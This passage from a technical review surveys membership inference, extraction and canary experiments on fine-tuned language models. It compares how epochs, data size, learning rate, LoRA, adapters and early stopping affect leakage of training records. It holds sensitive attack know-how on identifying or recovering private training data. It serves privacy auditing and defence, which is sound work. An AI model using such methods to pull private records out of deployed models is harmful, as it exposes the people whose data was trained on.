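| 250,000 | 0.542 (0.15) | 0.595 (0.34) | 0.724 (0.84) |

EZ-MIA had the highest AUC of the three attacks at every dataset size, and Ilić and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust to larger datasets. However, all three weakened by about the same proportion, each losing roughly half of its separation when the dataset was 25 times as large.

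That decline is slower than the square-root law predicts. The separation fell roughly in proportion to the number of records raised to the power −0.2, so halving it again would take about 30 times as much data. These results cover one model and one dataset, and don't include detection at a low false-positive rate. They still suggest that a hospital would gain little extra protection by expanding its fine-tuning set from 10,000 letters to 20,000.

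### Epochs, optimizer steps and learning rate

An optimizer step is one update of the weights, based on a batch of records. With *N* records, *E* epochs and batches of *B* records, the number of steps is

$$T = \frac{EN}{B}$$

It is impossible to change only one of dataset size, number of epochs, batch size and number of training steps. In the Qwen experiment, the batch size was 16, so three epochs took 1,875 steps with 10,000 sequences and 46,875 steps with 250,000. Training for 1,875 steps on the largest dataset would have shown the model only 30,000 sequences, or 12% of the data, once each. Training for 46,875 steps on the smallest would have repeated the data 75 times. The result applies to a developer who adds data and keeps the number of epochs fixed, which is realistic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

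A rough calculation helps to separate the effects. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of record *i*'s loss, as in the theory above, and suppose the gradients barely change during training. Each step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the average gradient of the batch. Over the whole run, the loss on record *i* then changes by about

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\frac{\eta E}{B}\Big[\lVert g_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} g_i\cdot g_j\Big]$$

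The first term in the brackets is the effect of training on the record itself, and the sum is the effect of all the other records. The learning rate and the number of epochs appear only as a product, so doubling one has the same estimated effect as doubling the other. Adding data doesn't change the first term, but it adds terms to the sum, and these help the model predict members and non-members alike.

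Real training departs from this estimate because gradients shrink as the model learns, later batches partly undo the effects of earlier ones, and AdamW, the optimizer that Ilić and colleagues used, rescales the updates. But the estimate explains why an experiment that raises both the number of epochs and the learning rate can't show which of them caused the leakage. It also suggests why more data dilutes a record's trace so slowly, because the record's own effect on the weights stays the same.

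Direct evidence on how the learning rate affects these attacks is scarce. Mireshghallah and colleagues used three rates (0.00002, 0.0001 and 0.001) but plotted the results together, so their graphs don't show the effect of the rate alone.

Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues halved the learning rate for GPT-2 to 0.00005 when they reran EZ-MIA, and the results on AG News and XSum changed little. Their test sets also differed from the original ones, so this is only weak evidence that a twofold change in learning rate has little effect.

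A low learning rate can't fully explain WBC's failure against GPT-2 on the Khan Academy-style texts. Chen and colleagues used a rate of 0.00005 for three epochs in that experiment, and in the rerun GPT-2 leaked heavily at the same rate on news articles.

Comparing checkpoints from a single run can confuse the effect of additional epochs with that of the learning rate, because many developers lower the rate gradually during training. Under such a schedule, a model saved after the first of three epochs has trained at a higher average rate than one from a run planned to last a single epoch. Running a separate, complete schedule for each number of epochs would avoid this problem. To isolate the effect of the learning rate, an experiment would fix the data, batch size and number of epochs, then compare the models both at the end of training and at equal validation loss.

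### The loss gap as a warning sign

Developers often monitor the gap between a model's validation loss and its training loss. If the two sets are equally hard for the base model, this loss gap equals the average record gain, which is the part of the improvement in a record's loss that comes from training on that record. The loss gap should therefore indicate leakage.

Within a single training run, attacks usually become more successful as the loss gap grows. In the GPT-2-XL experiment, the AUC rose with the gap at all three checkpoints, and Ran and colleagues saw the two rise together over ten epochs. Mireshghallah and colleagues also found that checkpoints with larger gaps, measured in perplexity, leaked more. But during their memorization-only phase, the gap stayed almost constant while the attack kept improving. The gap was therefore a poor indicator of increasing leakage in the phase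 where a developer is most likely to stop training.

The loss gap is less useful for comparing datasets. After three epochs, Llama-2 had a loss gap of 0.059 on AG News, 0.021 on MedQA and 0.007 on Open Assistant. The best attacks had AUCs of 0.765, 0.775 and 0.721, respectively. The largest gap is about eight times the smallest, but the AUCs are so close that chance could explain much of the difference, given the small test sets.

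Chen and colleagues provide a broader comparison. They trained Pythia models on eleven datasets, using the same schedule and 10,000 training texts for each. The table shows six of these datasets, with the loss gap calculated from the published perplexities.

| Dataset | Loss gap | WBC: AUC | WBC: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.002 | 0.784 | 2.8% |
| XSum | 0.007 | 0.903 | 13.7% |
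| CC-News | 0.008 | 0.906 | 8.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 0.019 | 0.901 | 16.3% |
| Khan Academy-style texts | 0.031 | 0.837 | 14.6% |
| Synthetic stories | 0.059 | 0.808 | 16.0% |

On XSum, the attack had an AUC above 0.9 even though perplexity was 9.17 on the training texts and 9.23 on held-out texts. Most developers would take such a small gap as a sign of healthy training.

Across all eleven datasets, the loss gap has a rank correlation of −0.29 with the AUC, which is no evidence of a useful relationship, and 0.66 with the TPR at 1% FPR. A large gap may therefore indicate that an attacker can confidently identify more members, but a small gap is not evidence that the risk is low.

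A small gap can coexist with a strong attack because the attack's success also depends on how much scores vary between records. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by *G*, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{G}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On XSum, fine-tuning lowered the loss by only 0.016 more on members than on non-members, compared with 0.059 on the synthetic stories. But the plain ratio's AUC was higher on XSum, at 0.796 against 0.719. By this formula, scores varied about five times as much between stories as between news articles, which more than cancelled out the larger difference in the averages.

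A developer can avoid this problem by running an attack directly. The developer knows which records are members and can set aside similar ones before training, so they can easily measure the TPR at each checkpoint. Ilić and colleagues suggest using EZ-MIA this way, though they note that three checkpoints are too few to establish how well it would work.

### Differences between tasks and texts

The choice of data can matter more than any of these settings. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned several models on three more datasets, using the same number of epochs, learning rate and batch size. Each table cell shows the share of members that EZ-MIA found at a 1% false-positive rate.

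| Model | Enron emails | German web text | PubMed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters) | 1.7% | 5.7% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek (8 billion) | 3.3% | 9.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 3.4% | 7.4% | 6.5% |

In the DeepSeek model, the attack's detection rate was 14 times as high for PubMed medical abstracts as for emails. But PubMed abstracts aren't always easy to detect, since the attack found only 6.5% of them in the larger Qwen model. Qwen's pretraining may have already covered much of this public text, leaving fine-tuning less to change. Emails may have a low true positive rate (TPR) because they often quote each other, which raises the attacker's threshold. A low TPR therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model memorized little.

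Attack success also varies by task under the same training schedule. For example, the ICP-MIA attack of Lu and colleagues found a share of members three times as large for news summaries as for medical conversations.

Part of the difference may come from which tokens the model trains on. Lu and colleagues note that developers commonly calculate the loss only on the response, not the prompt. For a model that learns to write summaries, the loss then covers every word of the summary, while for one that learns to label articles as "sports" or "business", it covers only a word or two. All else being equal, the labelling model should retain less information about each article.

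Leakage varied widely between datasets in these comparisons, but they don't show that one type of task is safer than another, because the texts changed along with the task. A better experiment would fine-tune one model to summarize a set of articles and another to classify the same articles, for the same number of steps, and then attack both.

### Stopping at the lowest validation loss

Early stopping, a standard precaution against overfitting, keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss instead of the last one. A developer might reasonably hope that it also prevents leakage.

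The main EZ-MIA experiments directly test whether early stopping prevents membership inference. Ilić and colleagues trained for up to three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 500 held-out sequences. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack still found 82.6% of the XSum members in fully fine-tuned GPT-2, 98.6% in GPT-2-XL and 99.0% in Llama-2. Even at 0.1%, it found 98.1% in Llama-2. With the same stopping rule, it detected only 1.7% of the Enron emails in DistilGPT2, so the rule guarantees neither a high nor a low detection rate.

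Early stopping fails as a privacy measure because validation loss does not measure the record gain. Validation loss reaches its minimum when further training no longer helps on new text. By then the model has trained on every record at least once, unless that minimum falls within the first epoch. In the GPT-2-XL experiment, one pass exposed more than half of the members.

Early stopping is still better than training for more epochs. In Ran and colleagues' experiments, the best AUCs for Llama-2 were between 0.72 and 0.78 after three epochs and rose towards 1.0 by the tenth. Mireshghallah and colleagues go further than the usual rule and advise stopping early in the plateau, which in practice could mean keeping the earliest checkpoint whose validation loss is close to the minimum. None of these researchers measured how much privacy this gains for a given loss of accuracy, so developers would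 have to test it on their own models.

### How strong the evidence is for each setting

| Setting | Effect on membership leakage | Size in the best available test | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More epochs | Increases it | 54.1% of members found after one epoch, 90.2% after three (GPT-2-XL, 1% FPR) | Strong on direction, with three studies in agreement; the size varies by model and data |
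| More records, same number of epochs | Reduces it slowly | AUC from 0.870 to 0.724 with 25 times the data | Moderate; one model and one dataset, with more steps as well as more data |
| Higher learning rate | Probably increases it | No clear change on two datasets when the rate was halved | Weak; no controlled test |
| More optimizer steps, same number of epochs | Unknown | None | None that separates steps from data or batch size |
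| Different task or text | Can raise or lower it | 3.3% of emails and 46.4% of medical abstracts found in the same base model after fine-tuning (1% FPR) | Strong that leakage varies; weak on the cause |
| Stopping at the lowest validation loss | Reduces it compared with longer training, but doesn't prevent it | Up to 99.0% of members still found (1% FPR) | Strong that it isn't sufficient; weak on how much it helps |

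## Experiments that compare full fine-tuning, LoRA and other adapters

In one experiment on the same model and data, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA cut the share of members that an attack found from 82.6% to 1.5%. Part of this drop may come from LoRA fitting the data less closely, in which case training the adapter to the same quality as full fine-tuning would remove some of the protection.

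### Head-only tuning in GPT-2

In an early comparison from 2022, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that training fewer weights can make leakage worse. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in several ways, chose checkpoints with similar validation perplexity, and ran the plain ratio attack at a 10% false-positive rate, where guessing would find 10% of members.

| Weights trained | Number of weights | Validation perplexity | Members found |
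|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only (head-only tuning) | 38.6 million | 23.93 | 81.6% |
| One of the 12 blocks (four trials) | 7.1 million | 23.35 to 24.39 | 20.8% to 22.6% |
| All weights | 124.4 million | 23.05 | 19.2% |
| Large bottleneck adapters | 7.1 million | 23.62 | 16.8% |
| Small bottleneck adapters | 0.9 million | 21.75 | 15.2% |

The researchers attribute the result for head-only tuning to the number of weights and their position at the end of the network, where the model predicts the next word. In their other tests, training closer to the output did not consistently leak more. Training the first, fifth, eighth or twelfth block made little difference, and on the Penn Treebank, training blocks 7 to 12 gave a better balance of perplexity and leakage than training blocks 1 to 6. They concluded that how the trainable weights are spread through the network affects how much the model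 learns before it starts mainly memorizing. The table is consistent with this, since the large adapters leaked slightly less than a single block with the same number of weights.

Later studies found less leakage from head-only tuning than from full fine-tuning. In *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained six models on WikiText for five epochs with identical settings and ran the loss attack. On GPT-2-XL, the attack's AUC was 0.990 for full fine-tuning, 0.628 for head-only tuning and 0.490 for LoRA. The three methods ranked in the same order on all six models.

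The two studies probably disagree because the 2022 study compared models at similar perplexity, while Hou and colleagues compared them after the same number of epochs. In the 2022 experiments, full fine-tuning finished its first phase of learning soonest and head-only tuning took longest. A head-only model needs more training to reach a given perplexity, and it memorizes records during that training. A method that learns slowly can therefore look safe when methods are compared after five epochs but dangerous when they are compared at equal perplexity, and the same could be true of LoRA.

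### Full fine-tuning and LoRA after the same training

Ilić and colleagues report the largest differences between full fine-tuning and LoRA. They tuned three models both ways on XSum news articles and attacked them with EZ-MIA.

| Model | Full: AUC | Full: TPR at 1% FPR | LoRA: AUC | LoRA: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.993 | 82.6% | 0.553 | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 0.998 | 98.6% | 0.835 | 7.7% |
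| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.999 | 99.0% | 0.840 | 17.6% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the shares for Llama-2 were 98.1% and 4.3%.

Ilić and colleagues conclude that privacy risk depends mainly on the tuning method, not the size of the model. Their fully fine-tuned models all leaked heavily, which fits that conclusion, but among their LoRA models, the share of members found was about twelve times as high on Llama-2 as on GPT-2. Hou and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the loss attack, where LoRA's AUC was below 0.5 on five models with up to 1.5 billion parameters but 0.787 on Llama-2. They suggest that LoRA doesn't memorize much until it has enough trainable weights.

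Ran and colleagues instead adjusted the rank so that adapters on models of different sizes had about the same number of weights. On AG News, leakage rose with the size of the base model up to about a billion parameters and then fell. Larger adapters therefore can't explain the rise.

LoRA-Leak, an evaluation by Ran and colleagues, found that LoRA models are vulnerable to membership inference, contrary to the impression that fine-tuning data is safe because LoRA trains so few weights. With a range of attacks and the base model as a reference, it reached AUCs above 0.7 on Llama-2 after only three epochs. An earlier study by Wen and colleagues had reported that LoRA resisted membership inference, but it used only one attack.

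LoRA-Leak's results are compatible with the large reductions on XSum. LoRA-Leak didn't include any fully fine-tuned models, so it shows that LoRA models leak, but not that they leak as much as fully fine-tuned ones. The data also matters. On AG News, EZ-MIA found more members in a LoRA-tuned Llama-2 than in a fully fine-tuned GPT-2.

### Conflicting results for LoRA on GPT-2

Fu and colleagues reported heavy leakage from GPT-2 fine-tuned with LoRA on XSum, while Ilić and colleagues found almost none with the same model, method and data source.

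| | Fu and colleagues | Ilić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | SPV-MIA | EZ-MIA |
| AUC | 0.944 | 0.553 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 42.1% | 1.5% |
| Epochs | Up to 10, with early stopping | 3, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 16 | 16 |
| Data | XSum | XSum, as 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens |

Ilić and colleagues don't list the training settings for this run, so the table gives the settings they used for all their other models.

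EZ-MIA isn't simply the weaker attack, since it beat SPV-MIA on all three XSum models on which Ilić and colleagues ran both.

The plain ratio's scores suggest that the two LoRA models leaked different amounts. The plain ratio had an AUC of 0.776 on Fu and colleagues' GPT-2. EZ-MIA outscored it in every experiment where Ilić and colleagues ran both attacks. If the same was true on their LoRA-tuned GPT-2, where EZ-MIA scored 0.553, the plain ratio would have scored lower than that. More than half of the gap between EZ-MIA's 0.553 and SPV-MIA's 0.944 on Fu and colleagues' model therefore probably comes from the models or the test data, and the rest from SPV-MIA's advantage over the plain ratio.

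The most obvious difference in training is the number of epochs. Other short runs gave similarly low results. Ran and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL with LoRA for three epochs at the same learning rate, and their best attack had an AUC of 0.603 on AG News, 0.546 on Open Assistant and 0.592 on MedQA. They argue that Fu and colleagues' models were inherently easy to attack because they were trained for ten epochs. But Fu and colleagues' GPT-2 model shows only mild overfitting. Its perplexity was 26.42 on training data and 28.31 on test data, and the loss attack on it had an AUC of only 0.628. Early stopping may also have ended its training well before the tenth epoch.

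Adapter size could be another reason. Fu and colleagues report that their adapter for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 33.55 million weights. That matches, for example, a rank-64 adapter on two attention matrices per layer, and is four times the size of a rank-16 adapter on the same matrices. Ilić and colleagues used rank 16 but don't say which layers they adapted. The test sets may differ too. To separate these explanations, a researcher could train one GPT-2 with LoRA, run both attacks after three epochs and again after ten, and then repeat the test with a larger adapter.

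### Leakage at equal task performance

Developers mostly need to know how much models leak when they perform a task equally well. *PrivAuditor*, a benchmark of tuning methods by Zhu, Chen and colleagues, measures both leakage and accuracy. The table gives its results for the plain ratio attack on a dataset about companies' engagement with climate policy, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Prompt tuning, P-tuning and prefix tuning keep the model's weights fixed and train vectors that act like extra text in front of the input.

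| Method | Llama-7B: AUC | Llama-7B: accuracy | T5-Large: AUC | T5-Large: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 0.629 | 66.4% | 0.609 | 63.1% |
| P-tuning | 0.636 | 67.6% | 0.694 | 62.3% |
| Prefix tuning | 0.648 | 67.1% | 0.626 | 63.7% |
| Bottleneck adapter | 0.675 | 66.9% | 0.691 | 63.9% |
| LoRA | 0.735 | 67.4% | 0.724 | 64.4% |
| Attention heads of the top two layers | 0.788 | 66.9% | 0.726 | 63.7% |
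| Full fine-tuning | 0.882 | 67.7% | 0.853 | 64.3% |

Before tuning, accuracy was 49.3% for Llama and 33.4% for T5. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached nearly the same accuracy, but LoRA's AUC was 0.147 lower on Llama and 0.129 lower on T5. This is the best evidence of all these comparisons that LoRA leaks less at equal performance.

The evidence has a weakness, though. On Llama, the accuracy of every method ended within 1.3 percentage points of the others, so it seems to have reached a ceiling. A model can continue to memorize after its accuracy stops rising, as GPT-2 did while its validation perplexity stayed flat. The fully fine-tuned models may have reached the ceiling early and spent the rest of their training memorizing. If so, stopping them sooner would have kept the accuracy and narrowed the gap in leakage. A fairer comparison would plot leakage against accuracy at every checkpoint.

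The 2022 study did this with perplexity for bottleneck adapters and found that they had only a small advantage. Small adapters leaked 15.2% of members and full fine-tuning leaked 19.2%, although the adapters also had better perplexity. This only hints that the gap would shrink for LoRA too, because the plain ratio is a weak attack and bottleneck adapters aren't LoRA.

The learning rate is another reason to expect a smaller gap. Ilić and colleagues and Hou and colleagues each used one rate for all methods, which puts LoRA at a disadvantage because it learns best at a higher rate than full fine-tuning. The LoRA-tuned GPT-2 with an AUC of 0.553 may have learned little from XSum. Ilić and colleagues don't report task performance for each tuning method, so their results can't rule this out.

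LoRA models with the same validation loss can leak different amounts. Ran and colleagues varied dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter at each training step. On AG News, raising the dropout rate from 5% to 95% left Llama-2's validation loss at 1.098 but lowered the best attack AUC from 0.765 to 0.610. On MedQA, the AUC fell from 0.775 to 0.691, while the loss rose from 0.950 to 0.959. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, had almost no effect on leakage or loss.

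LoRA therefore probably leaks somewhat less than full fine-tuning at equal performance, but a developer shouldn't expect anything like the 55-fold reduction on GPT-2.

### The number of weights, rank and adapted layers

Several of these papers attribute LoRA's lower leakage to its small number of trainable weights, which leave less room to memorize individual records. Fu and colleagues tested this explanation by tuning LLaMA with four methods and running SPV-MIA on each resulting model. One of the methods, (IA)³, trains only factors that scale some of the network's internal values.

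| Method | Trained weights | WikiText: AUC | AG News: AUC | XSum: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 33.55 million | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.937 |
| Prefix tuning | 5.24 million | 0.943 | 0.897 | 0.931 |
| P-tuning | 1.15 million | 0.922 | 0.879 | 0.924 |
| (IA)³ | 0.61 million | 0.914 | 0.873 | 0.911 |

The AUC falls with the number of trained weights on all three datasets, as the explanation predicts, but the difference is small. It was at most 0.037 lower when 55 times fewer weights were trained. The methods also differ in where and how they change the network, which may account for some or all of this drop.

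Ran and colleagues' best attack on Llama-2 fine-tuned with (IA)³ on AG News had an AUC of only 0.551, compared with Fu and colleagues' 0.873 on the original LLaMA. Ran and colleagues' adapter was the larger of the two, at 1.5 million weights. As with LoRA on GPT-2, the two studies used different training lengths and attacks, and these differences seem to matter much more than adapter size.

Where LoRA is applied within the model also affects attack success. Ran and colleagues moved LoRA between parts of Llama-2, adjusting the rank to keep the number of LoRA weights roughly constant. In each layer, the "up" and "gate" matrices expand the model's internal state and the "down" matrix shrinks it. The table gives the best AUC on AG News.

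| Adapted matrices | Rank | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All attention, up, gate and down | 4 | 0.765 |
| Up, gate and down | 6 | 0.755 |
| Up and gate | 9 | 0.739 |
| Gate only | 18 | 0.706 |
| Up only | 18 | 0.692 |
| All attention | 8 | 0.601 |
| Down only | 18 | 0.585 |

Adapters on the up and down matrices have the same rank and number of weights, but their AUCs differ by more than 0.1. The low score for attention fits Tan and colleagues' finding that attention adapters store less per weight. The down matrix also scores low, so the difference isn't simply between attention and the rest of the layer. Some of the protection came from a poorer fit, since validation loss was 1.110 with only the down matrix adapted and 1.098 with all the matrices adapted. On GPT-2-XL and Pythia, too, the three placements that leaked least all left out the up matrix.

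Hou and colleagues also found that adapting what they call the projection layer leaked more than adapting attention. On Llama-2 and WikiText, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.552 for attention, 0.579 for the projection layer and 0.616 for both. However, they report 0.787 for attention adapters in their main comparison, with the same model, dataset and attack, and don't explain the difference, so the order of the three placements is more trustworthy than the exact values.

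Rank alone is a poor guide to risk, because the number of trained weights also depends on which matrices are adapted. A rank-4 adapter on every matrix in Llama-2's layers has about 10 million weights, more than the 8.4 million of a rank-16 adapter on two attention matrices per layer. None of these membership experiments varied the rank while keeping everything else fixed. Ilić and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, which used only rank 16 with a scaling constant of 32.

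Ran and colleagues also tried two LoRA variants on Llama-2, and neither changed the best AUC much. DoRA, which treats the size and direction of weight changes separately, raised it by 0.004 to 0.008. QLoRA stores the base model at lower numerical precision to save memory. At 4 bits, it lowered the AUC by 0.024 to 0.030 and had a slightly higher validation loss.

### Methods that train only a prompt

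Hou and colleagues recommend prompt-based methods as the more private choice. For Llama-2 on WikiText, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.487 against P-tuning and 0.787 against LoRA, and P-tuning also had the lower validation perplexity (7.59, compared with 8.27). Their table doesn't include the base model's perplexity, so it doesn't show how much either method improved the model. If the trained prompt had barely changed the model, the attack would also score near chance, and LoRA's higher perplexity could mean that it had already overfitted after five epochs.

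They explain the low leakage with a result by Petrov, Torr and Bibi. Suppose an attention layer's output at position *i* is $t_i$ without a prefix. If a trained prefix receives a share $a_i$ of the attention and contributes the vector *v*, the output becomes

$$t_i' = a_i v + (1-a_i)\,t_i$$

The prefix shifts and shrinks the layer's output but can't change the relative attention given to the real tokens. Hou and colleagues argue that this limited change adapts the whole model to a task without fitting it closely to individual records.

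The equation describes a single layer. In a deep network, later layers receive altered inputs, so their attention can change. Fu and colleagues' results are a more direct objection, because SPV-MIA had AUCs of 0.897 to 0.943 on prefix-tuned LLaMA. Hou and colleagues used only four simple attacks, and similar attacks did poorly even on Fu and colleagues' LoRA models. The near-chance scores in Hou and colleagues' experiments are therefore weak evidence that trained prompts protect records from a stronger attacker.

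### Extraction from LoRA models

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, measured how much of their fine-tuning text GPT-2 models reproduced. They fine-tuned the models for ten epochs on scientific papers published after GPT-2's release, and repeated each text up to 20 times in the dataset. They then gave each model only a start-of-text marker, generated 1,000 samples, and used plagiarism-detection software to look for copied, paraphrased or condensed passages.

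Ten epochs of training on 20 copies of each text amount to 200 passes over it. At that level of repetition, the software flagged more than half of the fully fine-tuned model's samples as paraphrases of the training data. For LoRA, the rate stayed near zero at every level of repetition and every model size up to 1.5 billion parameters. It also stayed near zero for head-only tuning, although in this study that included training the last two transformer layers.

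Wang and Li used one learning rate throughout, so their comparison has the same weakness as the membership experiments. They say LoRA kept strong task performance, measured with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between generated and reference text. On medical conversations, GPT-2 scored 0.081 before tuning, 0.084 after full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples and 0.082 after LoRA. Because ROUGE-L barely changed even with full fine-tuning, it can't show that LoRA learned the task equally well.

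Wang and Li also scored how closely each sample matched the training texts in meaning, with 0.8 or more indicating a close match. Varying the rank made little difference. On the smallest GPT-2, the average score was 0.464 at both rank 16 and rank 32, with the scaling constant equal to the rank. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, doubling the scaling constant without dropout pushed a few samples above 0.8 and made the model worse at its task. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, fewer than five samples passed 0.8.

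This similarity score partly measures topic and style. On the smaller Llama, samples from the base model, which had not been fine-tuned on the data, had a higher median score than those from the LoRA versions. A sample that scores below 0.8 may therefore still contain private information. For example, a model could write a new letter containing a real patient's phone number, and the similarity score and the plagiarism software might both miss it.

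The number of samples also limits the conclusion. If none of 1,000 samples contains copied text, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who generated a million samples might collect about 3,000 copied passages. Wang and Li acknowledge that more advanced extraction attacks might recover more. They also didn't prompt the models with the actual beginnings of training texts.

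The extraction evidence supports only the claim that LoRA models rarely reproduce training passages when sampled without a prompt under ordinary settings. Membership inference attacks can still identify records used to train LoRA models, though usually less successfully than with fully fine-tuned models after the same training. None of these comparisons ran both kinds of attack on the same LoRA model. They also leave open how much LoRA leaks at its own best learning rate, how rank alone affects membership inference, and whether an attacker who knows part of a record could recover the rest.

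## Experiments that plant or remove chosen records

An attack on existing texts has to separate the effect of training on a record from how predictable the record already was. Experimenters can avoid this problem by writing their own record, called a canary, planting it in the fine-tuning data and testing the fine-tuned model for it.

A typical canary is a fixed phrase followed by a randomly drawn secret, such as "the secret number is 940955". Every other six-digit number was equally likely to be drawn, so the remaining 999,999 serve as non-members that match the secret in every relevant way. The rest of the fine-tuning data may train the model to write numbers, but it shouldn't favor 940955 in particular. Domain gain is therefore the same on average for every candidate, and if the model consistently assigns a higher probability to the true secret, the difference must come from training on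 the canary.

### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a score for this preference. The experimenter computes the model's probability for the phrase with each possible secret, sorts the results from most to least probable, and finds the rank of the true secret. With *R* possible secrets,

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 R - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying secrets in the model's order. A six-digit secret has *R* = 1,000,000, and log₂ 1,000,000 is 19.93. If the model ranks the true number first, the second term is log₂ 1 = 0, so the exposure is 19.93. This is the maximum, so researchers treat a six-digit secret as fully exposed at about 20 bits. A rank of 1,000 gives an exposure of about 10, and a rank in the middle of the list gives 1. The maximum depends on the number of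 candidates, so a four-digit code can't score above 13.29.

A secret that the model never saw can still have some exposure by chance. The probability that its exposure is at least *k* is about $2^{-k}$, which is 38% for an exposure of 1.4 and about one in 1,000 for an exposure of 10.

Even a secret that ranks first among the candidates may not appear in the model's ordinary output. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, "The random number is 281265017" was the most probable of a billion candidates, but the most probable first digit was 0. Always choosing the most probable next digit would therefore have missed the secret, though an attacker who searched several possible continuations could have found it.

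The effect of repetition depends on how much other data there is. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A canary repeated 10,000 times among more than a billion sequences had an exposure of only about 10. But a small translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized its canary after four copies. Both models were recurrent networks, an older design than the one used in today's language models.

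### A secret planted 50 times in GPT-2

Mireshghallah and colleagues (2022) planted 50 copies of "the secret number is 940955" in each of three fine-tuning sets for GPT-2. The table gives the exposure, averaged over three runs, with validation perplexity in brackets. The dataset names are inferred from the perplexities, since the team's other Wikipedia models had perplexities of about 22 to 24.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Head only | Large adapters | Small adapters |
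|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.42 (24.82) | 10.78 (28.76) | 14.54 (24.41) | 0.83 (25.26) |
| Penn Treebank | 7.03 (29.55) | 12.0 (31.24) | 12.40 (29.79) | 4.54 (29.41) |
| Enron emails | 1.32 (12.52) | 10.77 (13.51) | 2.02 (13.03) | 0.44 (12.81) |

No method fully exposed the secret, but exposure varied widely. An exposure of 14.54 corresponds to a rank of about 42 in a million, and 1.42 to a rank of about 374,000. On Wikipedia, an attacker would need a few dozen guesses against the model with large adapters and hundreds of thousands against the fully fine-tuned one, although the two models had similar perplexities.

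Adapters did not always leak less than full fine-tuning. On all three datasets, small adapters had the lowest exposure, but large adapters had higher exposure than full fine-tuning. The same large adapters leaked slightly less than full fine-tuning in the team's membership test on Wikipedia, so the ranking of methods can depend on the kind of attack.

The evidence is weak. Each result rests on a single planted number, 940955, which the base model may already have ranked unusually high or low. The team also picked checkpoints with a good balance between perplexity and leakage, so the methods may have trained for different numbers of epochs. The gap between 1.32 and 2.02 on the emails could easily be chance. But an exposure of 14.54 would occur by chance only about once in 24,000 tries, so the large adapters almost certainly memorized the secret on Wikipedia.

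### Rare tokens as secrets

*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that using random tokens as canaries underestimates the risk, because models memorize some other secrets more easily. Model developers have often used such canaries and concluded that their models memorize little.

They built each canary from a passage of ordinary text and a single secret token, trained the model for roughly one pass over the canaries, and ran the plain loss attack. They compared several ways of choosing the secret: a random token, one of the rarest tokens in the fine-tuning data, a token that seldom follows the one before it (a rare pair), and a new token added to the model's vocabulary. The table shows the share of canaries the attack found at a 1% false-positive rate on PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which people describe themselves.

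| Model | Random | Rarest token | Rare pair | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 4.4% | 11.4% | 20.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-2-XL | 42.8% | 56.0% | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | 4.2% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 44.2% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 28.2% |

Training sharply raises the probability of rare tokens, as it does for any improbable token. Few other records contain them, so little else in the data changes their probability. A new token is the extreme case, because only the canaries train the weights that produce it.

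When Panda and colleagues raised the learning rate for Llama from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the share of new-token canaries found rose from 28.2% to 54.6%. This is more direct evidence than the membership experiments on ordinary text that a higher learning rate increases leakage. The higher rate also made the model somewhat worse, raising validation perplexity from 9.43 to 10.07.

The secret's length and the training objective also affect the detection rate. Extending the random secret from one token to eight raised the rate on the smallest GPT-2 from 4.4% to 24.8%. These experiments calculated the loss only on the secret. When training and testing used the loss on the whole passage, detection of new tokens in the small Qwen model fell from 49.6% to 13.2%, partly because the other tokens added noise to the attack's score.

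A canary should not be too strange. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) created canaries by prompting a language model to write fake Enron emails at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model choose improbable tokens more often, so the emails range from ordinary business prose to near-gibberish. The researchers then fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with LoRA on about 466,000 real emails mixed with these canaries.

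Emails generated at high temperature were the easiest to identify as members, while strings of purely random tokens were harder unless the data contained 30 copies of each. When the attacker instead had to predict a canary's last ten tokens from its first 50, emails with more ordinary text leaked most.

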